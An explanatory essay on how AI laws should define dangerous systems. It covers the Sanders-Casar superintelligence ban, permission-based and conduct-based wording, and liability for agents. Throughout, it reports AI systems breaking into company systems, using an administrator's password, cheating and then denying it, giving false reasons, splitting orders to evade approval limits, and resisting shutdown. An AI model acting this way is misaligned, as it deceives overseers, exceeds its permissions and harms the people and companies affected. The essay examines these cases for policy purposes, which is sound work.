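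The bill also bans less capable systems if they have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and one is enough. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has it, even internally. The list includes these five:

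| Trait | Closest property in alignment research |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development | None, though it could make dangerous systems arrive sooner |
| Getting around restrictions to hack into computers | Oversight evasion, if the restrictions are there to control the system |
| Deceiving humans | Deception, but without the link to a goal |
| Modifying its own functions | A possible means of oversight evasion |
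| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | None, since the danger is mainly misuse by people |

None of these five traits is goal-directedness. The second definition of superintelligence comes closer, because disempowering humanity would take a plan, but it too describes what a system could do. The sponsors' summary lists resistance to being switched off, perhaps the clearest example of oversight evasion, as a capability that a new federal agency would ensure is removed. Common Dreams describes the bill as prohibiting programs with this capability.

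Most of the bill's traits are capacities, which makes the one about deception far too broad. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie when a user asks for one, for a novel or a game of bluff, so an honest model may have the same capacity to deceive as a dishonest one. A trait based on a tendency to deceive would fit the danger better, but whether the bill covered a system would then depend on unreliable test results.

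### Would the bill outlaw existing AI?

Reason argues that the bill would ban models already in use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' press release, which said that today's models can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers and can "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities correspond to traits on the bill's list.

The argument about research is weaker than Reason suggests. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI was being used in research. Reason accepts that people could dispute whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but argues that "automate" applies anyway. A model that runs experiments chosen by people has automated part of the process, but a court might require more than that. The traits about hacking and deception are harder to dispute, because OpenAI's agents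 broke into another company and most of the models the UK's AI Security Institute caught cheating wouldn't admit it. The charge therefore seems right for frontier models, and for deception it probably also applies to much weaker ones.

Casar had said in September that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that the technology could lead to medical breakthroughs. This doesn't answer the charge, because a law could allow a program that detects tumours and still ban every leading chatbot.

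A better reply from supporters is that the legislation may be meant to ban today's most advanced models. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes the aim as stopping companies from building "machines humans cannot control". If the frontier models of 2026 are already such machines, a definition isn't too broad because it covers them. But this reply doesn't justify covering a small, old chatbot that can write a lie. If the sponsors mean to ban current products, they should say so plainly.

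Vague wording matters more in this bill than in most because its penalties are severe. Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, and Reason points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. If managers at the bank with the lending agent had read that models of this kind sometimes deceive people, they could, on a literal reading, be guilty of recklessly deploying one.

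Some critics of the ban share the sponsors' worries. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and sees arguments for a temporary pause, but thinks a permanent ban imposed by one country goes too far. In November, Casar himself said an important priority for the next Congress was a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. According to Reason, the current bill uses that term once and never defines it, so a narrower bill would need a new definition.

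Other bills use similar ideas to decide what the government should study. MIRI, a research institute that focuses on the dangers of superintelligence, endorses one Senate bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. It says the bill would direct evaluators towards loss of control and scheming, among other risks. The bill text on Congress.wiki also includes self-replication among the behaviours that officials would have to analyse when they recommend permanent rules. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which the Office of Rep. Whitesides presents as a response to AI's growing role in building AI, would track self-improvement. An imprecise word does less harm in these bills than in a criminal law, because two evaluators who disagree about whether a model was scheming can both explain their views in a report, while a jury has to decide whether someone goes to prison.

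### Permissions instead of minds

Osmond and Jego would remove the mental language from the definition. They explain that a language model becomes an agent when a developer puts it inside a loop. A surrounding program prompts the model for text, treats part of the text as a command, runs the command with an outside tool, and adds the result to the model's next input. It repeats these steps until a stopping condition is met. How the agent can affect the world therefore depends on which commands the program will run.

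On this view, regulators shouldn't ask whether a model "reasons" or makes "judgment calls". Osmond and Jego criticise the European Data Protection Supervisor for warning that agents might "autonomously determine new uses for personal data". If an agent uses data it shouldn't have, they would look for the developer who failed to restrict its access. They also criticise an Australian state's guidance for saying that agents learn and remember. In a typical agent, the model doesn't change during use, and its "memory" is stored text that the surrounding program looks up and adds to the input. An inspector can read this text, unlike a person's memory.

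A law based on permissions would be fairly precise and practicable by Schuett's standards. An inspector can check whether an agent may delete files, spend money or reach the internet, and whether its logs are complete. The approach also shows a weakness in laws based on model size. Osmond and Jego point out that a huge model that only writes text has no agency, while a smaller, older one that can change a live database has a great deal.

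However, mental language is hard to avoid. Osmond and Jego propose defining an agentic system as software that "pursues defined goals" by perceiving its context and planning. They are right that a model works by predicting text, but this doesn't settle whether it has goals in the relevant sense. A chess program works by calculation, but the best short explanation of its moves is that it is trying to win. The formal measures of goal-directedness require only this kind of explanation.

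Osmond and Jego's claim that the instructions in a system prompt strictly bound an agent's behaviour is also too strong. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face attack and acknowledged to one another that they were violating what their supervisors had asked. Osmond and Jego, who wrote before the attack, could fairly reply that the containment failed and that a law should hold OpenAI responsible for that failure. But an inspector who read a list of the agents' permissions beforehand would have been wrong about what they could reach.

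Permissions also do little to prevent deception. The lending agent that hid its use of the postcode only read the applicant's file and wrote a recommendation, both of which it was allowed to do. Access controls would have stopped it only if they had kept the postcode out of the file.

### Describing what the system did

A statute could describe an act instead of defining a kind of mind or software. For example, it could require a report whenever an AI system "acted outside its permissions" or "gave its overseer false information". Neither phrase requires anyone to determine the system's goals. The table compares this wording with a rule that only requires companies to restrict and log their agents' actions.

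| What happened | Rule on permissions and logs | Wording based on conduct |
|---|---|---|
| The lending agent gave a false reason | Probably no breach | Covered |
| The bank's agent used an administrator's password | Breach, because the bank left the password where the agent could read it | Covered |
| Claude entered real companies' systems after being told it was in a simulation | Breach, because the test had internet access | Depends on whose permission counts |
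| The purchasing agent split a large order into three | No breach if each order was under the limit | Not covered |
| An agent misread a blurred payslip | No breach | Covered, though it was an honest mistake |

Drafters could fix the Claude case by counting the permission of the affected computers' owners as well as the developer's. The companies whose systems Claude entered hadn't given permission, whatever Claude's instructions said. This change would also remove the need to decide whether the break-ins were an alignment failure or an operational one.

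The misread payslip is a more serious problem. If an agent handles 5,000 files a month and gets a fact wrong in 2 per cent of them, the bank would have to report 100 incidents a month, and the regulator would soon stop reading them. A better wording would cover only false information about the system's own actions. It would then apply to an agent that says it checked a payslip it never opened, a claim the logs can disprove, but not to an agent that misread the payslip.

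This narrower wording works less well for the reasons a model gives for its decisions. These need not be true, as Reed and colleagues note, so false reasons may be common even without deception. A log wouldn't reveal the lending agent's use of the postcode either. It probably makes more sense here to require that old applications be rerun regularly with one detail changed than to require that every false reason be reported.

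The split order shows what the law misses when it ignores purpose. Each order was within the agent's limit, and the agent said nothing false. A drafter could write a rule that adds up all orders to one supplier within a week, but the next agent might use two suppliers. US law addresses a similar problem by making it a crime to split up cash deposits for the purpose of keeping a bank from reporting them. An investigator could look for a similar purpose in an agent by rerunning the purchase without the approval rule and seeing whether the agent still splits the order.

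Wording based on conduct also can't classify a model before it has acted. It suits incident reports and test results, but a law would still need another way to decide who must run the tests. The most workable approach seems to be combining a neutral definition with an agent's permissions, alongside duties for developers of frontier models. Terms like "goals" and "scheming" can then guide what evaluators look for, since a dispute over their meaning wouldn't affect whether the law applies.

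California's SB 53 could quite easily adopt such wording in its duty to report deception. If that duty instead covered a model that disabled monitoring or gave its developer false information about its actions, nobody would need to argue about what the model was trying to do. Developers would also have less reason to train models not to write down bad intentions, because the duty wouldn't depend on finding such intentions.

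### Responsibility when the system chooses the means

The wording may also affect whom people blame. In Carro and Lagnado's experiment on an AI that hacked bank accounts, participants saw the user as much less of a cause of the loss when the AI itself had chosen to hack.

This matters because companies buy agents to choose the means. If judges and juries reason like the participants, a company could look less responsible for a harmful act because it gave vaguer instructions. A statute that describes agents as systems that "decide" and "reason" might encourage that reasoning, though the experiment didn't test legal wording. The AI can't pay compensation, so the victim gains nothing when blame moves from the company to the software. However, causation is only one part of legal responsibility, and the participants still gave the user 51 out of 100, so they didn't see the user as innocent.

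Reed and colleagues explain why the law can't treat an AI agent as a tool and hold its user responsible for everything. Liability for faulty machines and for human agents usually depends on which risks someone could have foreseen and what precautions they took. An AI agent's choice of means is hard to foresee, and the knowledge needed to predict it is spread along the supply chain. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while a bank using the model knows its own business but may never hear about those weaknesses.

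They would keep the user as the main responsible party but give the others duties based on what each contributed, knew and could have prevented. In the case of the stolen password, the bank would be responsible for leaving it in a log file and for failing to restrict the agent. The developer would be responsible for not warning its customers if the agent was known to use passwords it came across.

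Contract law offers a simpler precedent. A United Nations model law cited by Reed and colleagues makes the user of an automated contracting system responsible for the system's deals, unless the other party knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way. The exception depends on what the human parties intended and knew, so a court can apply it without asking whether the software had intentions.
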